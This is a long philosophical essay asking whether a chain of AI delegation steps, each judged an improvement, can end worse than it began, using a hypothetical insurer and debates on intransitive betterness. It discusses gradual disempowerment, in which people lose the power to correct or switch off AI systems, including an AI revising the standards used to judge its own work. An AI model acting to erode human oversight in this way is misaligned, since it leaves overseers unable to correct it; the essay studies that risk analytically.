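# When Each Handover to AI Looks Better but the Result Is Worse: Intransitive Betterness and Its Rival Explanations

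## Why each step can look better and the end still be worse

Organisations tend to hand work to artificial intelligence through a series of small changes, called *delegation steps* here. In each step, people either hand a decision or task to an AI system or check the AI less than before. Each step can look like an improvement to the people who approve it, yet the same people may later judge the result worse than where they started. One possible explanation is that "better than" is intransitive, so a series of real improvements can leave things worse than they were at the start. There are several rival explanations, which call for different remedies.

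An insurance company might move from human to AI decision-making in ten delegation steps. At position 0, human adjusters decide every claim, managers hear appeals, and a committee writes both the rules on what the company pays and the standards for a good decision. At position 10, an AI system decides claims, hears appeals, and revises the rules the company uses to judge its work.

| Position | What changes | Why it looks better |
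|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI summarises each file; an adjuster decides | Adjusters spend less time reading |
| 2 | The AI recommends a decision, which the adjuster accepts or alters | Similar claims get similar answers |
| 3 | The AI pays small, undisputed claims on its own | Claimants have their money the same day |
| 4 | The AI decides all routine claims; adjusters review every refusal | The backlog disappears |
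| 5 | Adjusters review one refusal in twenty | Reviewers had seldom changed anything |
| 6 | The AI decides complex claims too; adjusters also see the ones it flags | Badly injured claimants wait weeks less |
| 7 | A second AI system takes over the adjusters' remaining work | Every refusal gets a check again |
| 8 | The AI hears first appeals; managers hear second appeals | Appellants have an answer within a day |
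| 9 | The AI hears second appeals as well | Managers had upheld nearly all its rulings |
| 10 | The AI revises the claims rules and the standards for a good decision | The rules keep pace with new kinds of loss and fraud |

Suppose the directors now compare position 10 with position 0 and judge position 10 worse. If the system wrongs a claimant, the claimant can't reach anyone with the power to put things right, and nobody at the company still decides what counts as a wrong. Yet the directors approved all ten steps, and when they reread the papers for each one, they find nothing they would have refused.

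The early positions are close to products already on sale. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) covers a system that its vendor, CLARA Analytics, calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. Position 10 is hypothetical, and the industry does not seem to be asking for it. Davis (2026) reports in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions* that claims leaders want people to keep making the decisions. A company that held to that preference would stop at position 2.

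### Gradual disempowerment

The insurer's case is a small example of a worry about whole societies. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture through many incremental handovers to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument for expecting it.

They start by observing that these large systems broadly give people what they want, though never completely, and that nothing guarantees this. People keep the systems responsive partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to run, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and recruits its police and soldiers from among them cannot ignore them for long.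 Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

If AI does the work, people lose both kinds of influence over these systems, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can also spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which spreads the problem beyond the economy. In the end, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that loss to be effectively irreversible.

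None of this requires an AI system to seize power or malfunction. Each system may do exactly what its user asked, while people and institutions go on "following their local incentives", including competitive pressure. The ordinary indicators may not give any warning either. In the milder version of the scenario, the economy grows quickly, crime falls and public services improve, while the human share in economic and political decisions shrinks. But people can have an incentive to take a step that is not better all things considered. Kulveit and colleagues nowhere argue that every handover is an improvement in that full sense, and their thesis does not require "better than" to be intransitive.

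The general press has also taken up the worry. In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem". In the same month Hochman (2026), in *AI may not take over the world*, told it as a fable about an AI adviser called Solomon. A city asks Solomon how to cut congestion by 20 per cent, and a ministry asks how to reduce smoking. The advice works both times. When someone asks how to halve road deaths, Solomon recommends automatic speed restrictions in cars, and when someone asks how to eliminate them, it recommends banning driving. To stop terrorism, it asks for people's messages, locations and purchases, because its plan would be 40 per cent less effective without them. People accept each time. The fable also contains the beginnings of an explanation, since every question names a single goal and leaves out what would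 be lost in reaching it.

Some scholars doubt that such a chain would run its course. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit the conflict and resistance that could slow or reverse the slide. This is a fair complaint about how likely the scenario is. In the insurer's case, adjusters might fight step 6, and a regulator might forbid step 8. But the objection does not settle how to judge a chain that nobody stops, or whether every step in it could have been an improvement.

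### Three claims that cannot all be true

One outcome is *better all things considered* than another when it ranks higher after an evaluator has counted everything that matters about both, not just one aspect or one party's interest. Position 5 may be better than position 4 in cost but worse in accuracy, and the all-things-considered comparison has to include both. In *Rethinking the Good*, a review of the philosopher Larry Temkin's book of the same name, Kraut notes that A can easily be better than B in one respect while B is better than A in another. But A and B cannot each be better than the other all things considered, and Kraut finds it hard to believe that this rule has exceptions.

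*Transitivity* is the rule that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, illustrates it with coffee. A hot cup is better than a lukewarm one, and a lukewarm one is better than none, so a hot cup is better than none. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, states the rule for betterness all things considered and for anything that can have value, including whole outcomes and lives. A *betterness cycle* is a chain in which each item is better than the one before it, yet the first is better than the last.

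The directors are inclined to believe two things about their company, and most people who think about the matter would add a third:

1. Every step was an improvement. Each position from 1 to 10 is better, all things considered, than the position before it.
2. The end is worse than the start. Position 0 is better, all things considered, than position 10.
3. Betterness all things considered is transitive.

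Any two of these can be true together. All three cannot.

One proof applies transitivity repeatedly. Here P0 to P10 are the positions, and ">" means "is better, all things considered, than". By claim 1, P2 > P1 and P1 > P0, so by claim 3, P2 > P0. Claim 1 also gives P3 > P2, so P3 > P0. Using claim 3 nine times in all gives P10 > P0. But claim 2 is that P0 > P10, and two outcomes cannot each be better than the other. The size of the steps makes no difference, because a thousand tiny changes would lead to the same contradiction after 999 uses of claim 3.

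The other proof uses numbers. Let v0 be the total value of position 0, v1 that of position 1, and so on. Then:

v10 − v0 = (v1 − v0) + (v2 − v1) + (v3 − v2) + … + (v10 − v9)

Each value between the first and the last appears on the right once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total change in value is therefore the sum of the changes at each step. If position 10 is worse than position 0, this sum is negative, so at least one bracket must be negative, which means that step made things worse.

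The directors cannot tell from the sum which step made the company worse off, or whether only one did. Suppose position 0 is worth 100. The company ends at 93 if nine steps each add 2 and one takes away 25, or if ten steps each take away 0.7. The directors should look for a single bad decision in the first case, but in the second every approval was slightly wrong.

The numerical proof is easier to grasp but relies on more assumptions. Muñoz separates them into three: one thing is better than another exactly when its value is higher; a thing's value stays the same whatever it is compared with; and values fall in a single order, like numbers on a ruler. Together these entail transitivity, because "greater than" is transitive among numbers. Anyone who doubts claim 3 will therefore reject at least one of these assumptions. The proof gives no independent reason to believe in transitivity, though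 people who already accept it can use numbers to keep track of which things are better.

The accounts can fail in two ways. First, position 5 may have one value when the directors compare it with position 4 and another when they compare it with position 6, so its two entries no longer cancel. Second, the rule for combining values can produce a cycle even when the values stay the same. Muñoz imagines three people choosing a snack for the group. Alan ranks apples above bananas above cherries, Betty ranks bananas above cherries above apples, and Chico ranks cherries above apples above bananas. If "better" means "better for most of them", apples beat bananas, bananas beat cherries, and cherries beat apples. Muñoz does not recommend this rule for weighing values, because it counts who gains but not how much. An insurer would still be following it if it approved any step with more advantages than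 drawbacks.

### The ways out

The directors have to reject at least one of the three claims, and the contradiction alone does not show which. Kraut reads Temkin's puzzles about transitivity the same way, as conflicts among several principles that all seem obvious, with transitivity only one of those that could be rejected. The directors can resolve the contradiction in four ways.

The directors may be wrong that the end is worse. Position 10 pays claimants within hours, and perhaps that is worth more than a human appeal that few of them used. If so, claim 2 is false, and only the directors' unease needs explaining.

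The directors may instead have mistaken some step for an improvement. At step 7, for example, they may have tried to weigh everything but overestimated how often the second AI system would catch the first one's errors. Claim 1 would then be false because they made an ordinary mistake about one of the ten comparisons.

The meaning of "better" may also have changed along the way. The directors could have been right about all ten steps in some sense of the word, but not in the sense that claim 1 requires. The change could be in whom the step was better for, since step 5 saves the company money but harms the claimants whose wrongful refusals nobody now catches. It could be in the measure, if step 8 was better in days per appeal and nobody recorded how many appeals were decided correctly. Or it could be in what the directors thought they were comparing. Position 5 is accurately described as position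 4 with less checking, but comparing it with position 0 draws attention to the equally accurate description of a company in which most people whose claims fail never have a human look at their case.

Kraut gives a sporting example of such a shift. Team A always beats team B through better pitching, B always beats C through better batting, and C always beats A through better strategy. A different standard settles each comparison, though it is tempting to call each winner the better team. Kraut takes the example as a reason to doubt that all-things-considered betterness must be transitive. The insurer's directors could draw a more modest lesson and check whether they used the same standard for all ten approvals.

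The last way out is to give up claim 3 and accept that the directors were right about every step and about the end, because betterness itself can form a cycle. This is *genuine intransitivity*, a betterness cycle that remains when the same evaluator applies the same complete standard to fully described outcomes. Some philosophers take the possibility seriously, chiefly because of spectrum arguments, which connect two extremes through many small trade-offs. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) explain in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments* that these arguments seem to produce such a cycle. Applying this explanation to the insurer's case requires more than rejecting transitivity. As Nebel notes, a person could reject transitivity without believing in cycles, by holding only that P10 is *not better* than P0 after ten improvements. The directors go further and hold that P0 is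 better than P10, so they need the full cycle.

The directors' values might change between the first step and the last, though all four ways out assume that they stay the same. Directors who cared a great deal at step 2 about a claimant's chance to argue with a person may, after some years with the system, care mainly about speed. They could then be right to approve step 9 by their new values and right to call the result worse by their old ones. The apparent cycle would come from combining judgments based on two different sets of values, neither of which contains a cycle.

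One reason to take this possibility seriously is that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, to find out how often AI undermines users' own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. The underlying paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), connects such effects to gradual disempowerment, since teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output departed from human values. A change in values would be a fifth explanation of the directors' predicament. To keep it separate from the other four, we can suppose that the directors hold the same values throughout, and compare all eleven positions by those values.

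## What genuine intransitivity of betterness would require

The insurer's directors can attribute the result to intransitive betterness only if five conditions all hold. One evaluator must make every comparison, using a single complete standard. The descriptions of the outcomes must be complete, including what happens later. Each step must be strictly better than the one before, and the end must be strictly worse than the start. If any condition fails, the apparent cycle has a more ordinary explanation.

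### The five conditions in the insurer's case

A single evaluator has to make all eleven of the directors' comparisons, one for each step and one between the end and the start. If the finance director settled the early steps and the claims director judged the end, the cycle may be only a disagreement between them. A board that votes is not necessarily a single evaluator either. Like Muñoz's three friends choosing a snack, directors with different but consistent rankings can approve a series of steps by majority and end up with a result most of them like less than the start.

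The standard has to be complete and stay the same across comparisons. A complete standard for the insurer would cover speed, cost, accuracy, a claimant's chance of reaching a person, and who controls the rules. Suppose the directors approved step 3 for its speed and step 5 for its savings, then judged position 10 by who controlled the rules. They would have used three standards, each of which could be transitive. A single standard may still give a factor more weight in some comparisons than in others, as long as the evaluator applies the same rule about when the weight changes. Without that allowance, the definition would rule out the best-known defence of genuine intransitivity from the start.

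The description of each position has to include what happens later. When the directors approve position 5, the company might employ thirty adjusters who know how to assess a claim. Ten years later, it might employ three. If the directors rank position 5 with thirty adjusters above position 4, and then rank position 6 above position 5 with three, they are using "position 5" for two different outcomes, so the two comparisons don't form a chain. Staying at position 5 permanently is also a different outcome from stopping there on the way to position 10.

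Each step has to be strictly better, and the directors' approval doesn't show that. People often approve a change because they see no reason to refuse it. At step 7, the directors might find the second AI system neither better nor worse than the adjusters it replaces, and a small extra saving might not make it better, as it would if the two were exactly equal. Philosophers call this relation *parity*. A chain that includes such a step can end in a worse outcome without violating transitivity.

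A cycle requires position 10 to be strictly worse than position 0. The directors must judge it worse even after counting every family that now waits hours instead of months for its money. If they only feel uneasy about position 10, or cannot rank it against position 0, they do not have a cycle.

### The case from pain

Philosophers who doubt transitivity have looked for an example that meets all five conditions, and the leading candidate concerns pain. Rachels (1998) argued against transitivity with cases of this kind, and Temkin developed them further. Carlson (2005), in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes one of Rachels's versions, which involves a single person's experience:

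- A: 1 year of excruciating agony
- B: 100 years of slightly less intense pain
- C: 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than in B
- and so on, down to Z: 10^50 years of mild pain

Each outcome seems worse than the one before it, because a hundredfold increase in duration outweighs a slight drop in intensity. Yet A seems worse than Z. Going from Z back to A, each step seems to be an improvement, but the series ends in agony. The apparent intransitivity is also hard to explain away in the usual ways, since only one person is affected and only the pain's intensity and duration vary.

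In *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, Temkin (2014) reports how audiences respond to the two judgments behind the case. He first asks whether it is better to suffer a pain for some time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. He then describes two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture that the victim later forgets, the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. At a lecture to about forty people, everyone preferred the shorter, more intense pain, and all but one preferred the life with the extra monthly bite and no torture. Temkin has asked thousands of people over the years and estimates that more than 95 per cent give these answers. His estimate does not come from a controlled survey, but nobody in the debate disputes that the judgments are common.

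Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails, but he now thinks that claim was too strong. The judgments and transitivity can't all be true, yet each is hard to give up. He compares himself to a juggler who must drop one of several fragile balls and keeps lunging to save whichever is falling.

### The same argument about delegation

To build a delegation version, suppose we could score human influence over a company from 100 (people decide everything) to 0 (people decide nothing), and could also score the service the company provides. The argument then has three premises:

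1. **Trade-off.** At every level of human influence, a large enough gain in service outweighs the loss of one point of influence.
2. **No price.** No gain in service outweighs the loss of all human influence.
3. **Finite steps.** One hundred losses of one point each lead from full influence to none.

The company starts at (100, s0), with full influence and service at level s0. By Trade-off, some higher level of service, s1, makes (99, s1) better than (100, s0), and some s2 makes (98, s2) better than (99, s1). After a hundred such steps the company reaches (0, s100). If betterness is transitive, (0, s100) is better than (100, s0), but by No price it is worse. Anyone who accepts all three premises must therefore give up transitivity.

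The premises are less secure here than in the pain case, beginning with Trade-off. Pain can always last longer, but an insurer can improve its service only so far. If a claim takes thirty days and the company cuts that to a minute, all later improvements in speed together can save at most another minute. Accuracy cannot rise above 100 per cent. At some point the company may have no improvement left to offer that is large enough to outweigh another point of influence.

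A similar reply is available in the pain case, but it is harder to defend. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, considers the view that extra duration eventually stops making a pain much worse. He rejects it because a vastly longer pain seems vastly worse, however long the original was. We need not say the same about faster insurance payments. The premise is more plausible for a whole society, where AI might bring medicine or wealth to ever more people over ever longer periods.

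The No price premise is stronger than the directors need. They only need to hold that position 10, with the service it actually provides, is worse than position 0. Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, weakens the pain argument in the same way. He compares a month of torture with a mosquito bite that lasts many years, because he doubts that people can judge what millions of years of a mosquito bite would be like. But the weaker premise makes Trade-off harder to defend, because the gains in service must be large enough to justify every step and still add up to no more than position 10 delivers.

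Handfield thinks the trade-off premise is the weakest in the pain argument too. It covers every neighbouring pair in the series, so one exception is enough to defeat it, whereas the judgment about torture and mosquito bites concerns just two starkly different outcomes.

### Steps that shrink

The finite-steps premise depends on the size of the steps, though it looks like the safest of the three. An insurer that hands over half of its remaining influence each time goes from 100 to 50, then 25, then 12.5, and never reaches 0. Every step could be an improvement, and every position could be better than the start, without any cycle.

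Voorhoeve and Binmore (2003), in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, raised this objection against Rachels and Temkin. They compared the spectrum argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches a tortoise because each time he reaches the place where it was, it has moved a little further on.

Carlson replies by distinguishing two readings of the trade-off claim. On the weaker reading, every pain has some slightly milder pain that would be worse if it lasted long enough. The differences in intensity can shrink along the series, so it may never reach mild discomfort. On the stronger reading, one fixed difference in intensity works for every pain, so the series reaches mild discomfort in a finite number of steps and the argument is valid. Carlson finds the stronger reading just as plausible as the weaker one. He adds that people can probably distinguish only finitely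 many levels of pain, so the steps could not shrink indefinitely anyway.

The delegation version above already uses a fixed step of one point, so the objection doesn't defeat it. Insurance claims also come in whole numbers, and a company that hands them over one at a time will eventually have none left. But the fixed step makes Trade-off harder to believe at the bottom of the scale. Going from 100 points to 99 might mean that people stop deciding claims for broken windscreens. Going from 1 to 0 might mean that they lose the power to switch the system off, their only way to recover the other 99. The two losses are the same size only because of how we drew the scale. The pain case has no comparable loss at the end, because its last step takes a person from one mild discomfort to a slightly milder one.

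### Whether value depends on the comparison

If the premises survive all this, someone who gives up transitivity still has to explain how betterness could form a cycle. Temkin offers an explanation by contrasting two views of what makes outcomes good.

On the *Internal Aspects View*, how good an outcome is depends only on what that outcome is like. The numerical proof that the directors' three claims conflict relied on this view. On the *Essentially Comparative View*, which factors matter, or how much they matter, can depend on what the outcome is compared with. When people compare two similar pains, they roughly multiply intensity by duration. When they compare torture with mosquito bites, they refuse to multiply, because torture wrecks part of a life and mosquito bites do not. If each method is right for the comparisons in which people use it, betterness need not be transitive.

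For the insurer, this would mean that the reduced checking at position 5 matters little when position 5 is compared with position 4, but a great deal when it is compared with position 0. The directors would have made no mistake at step 5. Position 5 would have no single value that they could use in every comparison.

Some philosophers hold that "better than" is transitive by definition. Temkin grants that people may use the words that way, but he uses them to mean that an impartial judge has most reason to rank A above B, after taking account of everything relevant to comparing those two. Whether betterness in this sense is transitive depends on what value is like, not on a definition. Dancy (2005) objects in *Essentially Comparative Concepts* that Temkin's idea of an essentially comparative concept combines two notions that need not go together, and he finds many of Temkin's arguments for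 it inadequate.

As the snack example showed, fixed values can produce a cycle too, and Muñoz extends the point to spectrum arguments. His example uses populations that differ in size and quality of life, and it carries over easily to delegation. Give three positions fixed scores for influence and service:

| Position | Human influence | Service |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 1 |
| Y | 60 | 2 |
| Z | 20 | 3 |

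Under one possible rule, if two positions differ by less than 50 points of influence, the one with better service is better. Otherwise, the one with more influence is better. Y then beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z, although no score has changed. The cycle needs only two steps, and neither is tiny.

The example proves that such a cycle is logically possible, but it does not make the rule attractive. Under this rule, a loss of 49 points never outweighs even the smallest gain in service, while a loss of 50 outweighs any gain. Muñoz calls the rules in his own version simplistic, and a defender of genuine intransitivity would need a better rule.

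Much ordinary decision-making depends on there being no such cycles. Temkin describes someone choosing among seven cars, who test-drives two, discards the worse, and compares the better one with the next. Six comparisons are enough to find the best car, but only if no discarded car is better than the final winner. The directors chose in the same way. After choosing position 1 over position 0, they did not compare position 0 with any position they reached in the next nine steps.

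### What happens when every position faces the start

Pummer begins the objection by making those missing comparisons, asking of each intensity of pain whether some duration of it would be worse than two years of torture. For torture the answer is yes, since three years are worse than two. For a hangnail, according to Rachels and Temkin, the answer is no. So somewhere in between there are two intensities that a person can barely tell apart, where enough years of the stronger pain would be worse than the torture but no number of years of the weaker pain would be.

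At that point, no amount of time can make up for a barely noticeable difference in intensity. Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity*. The trade-off claim was attractive because it seemed to rule this out. Someone who thinks that extra duration can always offset a slight difference between two neighbouring pains has the same reason to think so when comparing each of them with the torture. The argument does not assume transitivity, so giving up transitivity does not avoid the problem.

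A believer in the comparative view can reply that the difference matters more when torture is the alternative. Pummer answers that treating the two cases alike is plausible in its own right, just as transitivity is, and that even Temkin, who takes the comparative view seriously, is still drawn to transitivity. He concludes that the pain case gives a reason to reject transitivity, but one too weak to outweigh the strong reasons for accepting it. That seems about right, although someone fully convinced by the comparative view would not feel the inconsistency his argument depends on.

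We can ask the same question about delegation. At 99 points of influence, some level of service would make the company better than it was at the start, but at 0 points no level would. So the answer must change somewhere between two neighbouring points, perhaps 41 and 40. Such a sharp change looks absurd for pain, but it may not for an institution, because the lost point could contain the last effective power to overrule the system. But if the change is real, the sensible conclusion is that losing that point was never a slight loss. The directors should then reject Trade-off at that step and keep transitivity.

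In the insurer's chain, position 1 is better than position 0 and position 10 is not, so some position must be the first that is not better than position 0. Suppose it is position 8, where the AI starts to hear first appeals. Then the directors believe that position 8 is better than position 7, that position 7 is better than position 0, and that position 8 is not better than position 0. If betterness is intransitive, the directors must still hold all three judgments when they consider them together. Handfield points out that Temkin never identifies three such outcomes in the pain series. Temkin's premises imply only that they exist somewhere in it.

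### Cycles that run from good to bad

Nebel argues against betterness cycles without assuming transitivity. He relies instead on the principles that anything better than something good is also good, and that anything worse than something bad is also bad.

His test case is a series of lives that contain both pleasure and pain. The first has one year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. In each later life, the pleasure is slightly more intense but lasts half as long, and the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The last life has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain. By the reasoning of the original spectrum argument, each life is worse than the one before, since the pleasure is much shorter and the pain much longer, yet the last life is better than the first. Those who reason this way should also call the last life good and the first life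 bad, because no amount of mild pleasure makes up for the year of agony.

But if the first life is bad and the second is worse, the second is bad too. So is every later life, including the last, which was supposed to be good. Anyone who accepts the cycle must therefore say either that something good is worse than something that is not good, or that none of these lives is good or bad. Nebel finds both incredible.

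The weak point, if there is one, is in the two principles. They resemble a rule that holds for words like "tall": if one person is tall and a second is taller, the second is also tall. Temkin denies that all such words obey the rule. He imagines a head that gets hairier at each stage while the hair spreads less evenly, until the head has a large bald patch. Nebel replies that whatever makes one head hairier than another should also count towards whether it is hairy. He also appeals to reasons for wanting things. If we have strong reason to want one outcome and even stronger reason to want a second, it is hard to see how we could lack strong reason to want the second.

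The argument applies to the insurer if position 0 was good and position 10 is bad. Ten improvements on something good must end in something good, so at least one step was not an improvement. The argument does not challenge the directors if they think position 10 is less good than position 0 but still good. The argument matters more for gradual disempowerment, which is supposed to end in a plainly bad condition. People who think society today is good overall cannot hold that every step towards that condition would be an improvement, unless they reject Nebel's principle as well as transitivity.

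### Paying to go round in circles

The oldest objection to cycles is that betterness cannot form them, because acting on a cycle would be plainly irrational. Suppose the insurer pays a consultant £100,000 for each move to a better position. It pays ten times to get from position 0 to position 10, then judges position 0 better than position 10 and pays once more to return. It has spent £1.1 million to end up where it began, and it has the same reasons as before to set off again. Philosophers call this arrangement a *money pump*.

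Rachels and Temkin reply that people who believe in cycles can see what the trades lead to and refuse them. According to Temkin, the money pump depends on the rule that one should always take the better of the options available at the moment. That rule is bad for everybody, since anyone who followed it would never quit smoking or study for an exam.

Handfield thinks that this reply leaves too much unexplained. If the directors survey all eleven positions at once instead of choosing step by step, they find that each of positions 0 to 9 is worse than the next, and position 10 is worse than position 0. Since every position is worse than some other, the rule "choose the best" gives them no guidance. In the pain case, a person in this situation might as well choose at random and could end up with the torture. Handfield argues that an account of rational choice should explain why that would be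 a mistake. This leaves open whether someone who believes in cycles could supply a good stopping rule.

Handfield's proposal keeps transitivity. He imagines someone who accepts most of the trades along the pain series but refuses two, because neither option in either pair seems better and a small bonus does not change that. This person can rank torture below mosquito bites without contradiction, and refusing to swap options they cannot rank keeps them from trading in a circle. Nebel doubts that this works for the series from bad lives to good ones. He argues that if a bad life and one that is not bad are comparable at all, the bad life must be worse.

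Even a successful money pump would show only that the directors should not act on every judgment in the cycle. It would not show that any of the judgments was false, let alone which one. The pump also works only if the company can return to position 0 cheaply. A company that has dismissed its adjusters cannot buy back position 0 for £100,000, so it would go through the sequence once, at a high cost, and stay at the last position.

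### One person, or one united group

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes such a journey. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week the person may advance the dial by one setting and receive $10,000, but can never turn it back. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so there always seems to be a good reason to advance. Yet the high settings are so painful that the person would gladly return the whole fortune, up to $10 million, to be back at 0. Quinn thought most of us resemble the self-torturer in some way, for instance in liking to eat but also caring about how we look.

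Voorhoeve and Binmore (2006), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that the story as told is contradictory. If setting 0 is painless and no advance ever makes a difference to how the person feels, then setting 1,000 is painless too. So at least one advance must make a difference, perhaps by raising the chance of slight discomfort at any moment from 18 to 19 per cent. The person has to decide whether $10,000 is worth that extra risk for the rest of their life. People may disregard such differences when they compare neighbouring settings, but Voorhoeve and Binmore expect a rational person who sees where this leads to revise at least one preference.

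The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has applied Quinn's puzzle to environmental damage, which often builds up from effects that are negligible one at a time. She argues that such damage can happen even without the conflicts of interest usually used to explain it, in which each polluter gains at everyone else's expense. A unified collective with the same aims throughout can ruin itself by following preferences that are informed and understandable but intransitive. If that is right, the insurer's board could agree on everything and still go from position 0 to position 10 by steps that it preferred and would later regret. Merging rival companies or aligning everyone's interests would then not protect them.

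Andreou allows that such a group may act against its preferences. Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences* that Andreou, in a more recent book, accepts that disorderly preferences can be rational but denies that rational people always act on them. Rationality sometimes requires choosing against a preference, because acting on it every time would defeat one's own purposes.

### Preferring and being better

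Quinn's and Andreou's cases concern what people prefer, while genuine intransitivity concerns which outcomes are better. Preferences can form a cycle even when betterness does not. The insurer's ten steps each take away 0.7 from a total value of 100. If the directors cannot detect a change in overall value of less than 1 point but can see the faster payments at every step, they prefer each new position to the last. When they compare position 10 with position 0, they notice the 7-point difference and prefer position 0. Their preferences then form a cycle, even though the value of the company's position has fallen steadily from 100 to 93.

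The answers Temkin collects by show of hands are good evidence of how people judge pairs of outcomes, but they support a cycle in betterness only if those judgments are correct. The people who make them have usually not yet seen that they conflict with transitivity. It would be better to show people the whole series, point out the conflict, and ask which judgment they would now withdraw. Voorhoeve and Binmore expect rational people to withdraw one of the comparisons, but in Temkin's experience, people who know the arguments remain deeply divided over what to give up.

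## Cycles that come from the way steps are compared

Even if betterness is transitive, errors in how the insurer's directors compare one position with the next can make their judgments cyclical. They may ignore losses that look small, count how many measures improve without considering by how much, or treat a step that is not worse as better.

### Disregarding small differences

At position 4 in the insurer's chain, adjusters review every refusal, and at position 5 they review one in twenty. Suppose the company makes this change gradually, cutting the share reviewed by one percentage point a week for 95 weeks. It refuses 1,000 claims a week, 40 of them wrongly. A review costs £50 and always catches a wrongful refusal. Each cut saves £500 a week and lets through, on average, 0.4 more wrongful refusals a week. The directors see the saving in the accounts, but the increase in wrongful refusals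 is too small to notice. By the end, 38 people a week are losing money the company owes them.

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a short cut that can lead people through such a series, and Voorhoeve and Binmore use it to explain why people seem to prefer in circles. They call it *similarity-based choice* and set it out in three stages, following the economist Ariel Rubinstein. A person choosing between two options that differ in two respects proceeds like this:

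1. If one option is better in both respects, choose it.
2. If the options are similar in one respect but not in the other, disregard the similar one and decide on the other.
3. If neither stage settles the matter, use some other criterion.

When the directors compare reviewing 80 per cent of refusals with reviewing 79 per cent, neither option is better in both respects. At the second stage the percentages look similar but the costs, which differ by £500, do not, so they choose the saving. When they compare 100 per cent with 5 per cent, neither the percentages nor the costs look similar, so they reach the third stage and might decide that wrongful refusals matter most. They never ask whether £500 is worth 0.4 wrongful refusals. The short cut is attractive because they can avoid that question by comparing money with money and reviews with reviews.

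Three options are enough for a cycle. In an example that Voorhoeve and Binmore adapt from Tversky, an employer scores job applicants on intelligence and experience, and treats two scores as similar if they differ by no more than ε:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

The intelligence scores of x and y differ by only ε, so the employer decides on experience and picks x. For the same reason, the employer picks y over z. But x and z differ by 2ε in intelligence and 4ε in experience, so neither difference is small enough to disregard. If the employer decides this third comparison on intelligence, the employer picks z over x.

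This is the same kind of rule as the one in the last section that ignored any loss of less than 50 points of influence. Someone could defend it as a theory of what makes outcomes better, but the employer uses it because intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable, so a small gap may mean nothing. That gives the employer no reason to think that a real difference in intelligence doesn't matter. Similarly, the directors disregard the extra wrongful refusals because they can't see them, and would hardly say that the claimants don't count.

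### Why some step must make a difference

As we saw with Quinn's self-torturer, a series that starts painless and ends in agony can't consist only of steps that make no difference. So if the directors reply that each cut made no difference, they can't be right about every cut. In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) try to show where Quinn's argument goes wrong, and Voorhoeve and Binmore build on their work to explain what it means for two settings to feel the same.

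Suppose the self-torturer visits each setting many times and records whether he feels no discomfort, slight discomfort, great pain and so on. The same setting may feel different on different occasions, so he records the percentage of visits on which he has each feeling. Two settings feel the same if their percentages are identical. If every pair of neighbouring settings had identical percentages, setting 1,000 would be as painless as the lowest setting. It is not, so at least one pair of neighbours must differ.

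The argument works however small the steps are, and it does not require people to have unusually sharp senses. Even a crude meter that shows only whole kilovolts must change from 0 to 1 at some point if someone keeps raising the voltage a little at a time.

People may still find two neighbouring settings indistinguishable when they switch back and forth between them. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that how a setting feels may depend on the one before it. Coming straight from setting 0, a person might report very great pain 49 per cent of the time at setting 750 and 51 per cent at setting 751. Switching between the two, the same person might report it 50 per cent of the time at each. Memory could have a similar effect, if people remember the last setting as feeling like the present one.

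If people at the insurer have full influence at position 0 and none at position 10, at least one step between them must reduce that influence, however small the steps are. Staff may still sincerely report no change each month, because they are comparing this month with the last. An adjuster who joined at position 6 never saw position 0, and can only say that position 7 feels much like the job they were hired to do.

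### How often people choose in circles

Tversky designed five gambles to bring out this pattern. They ran from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00, with the chance rising by 1 in 24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge.

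Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices seemed likely to form cycles. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One participant took the bigger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the better odds in 85 per cent of choices between the two gambles at the ends of the series. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky counted five of these as statistically significant. The participants were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

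Cycles were less common when the steps were larger. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met Tversky's criterion for a cycle with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the gaps in probability. We would expect this if people discount small differences.

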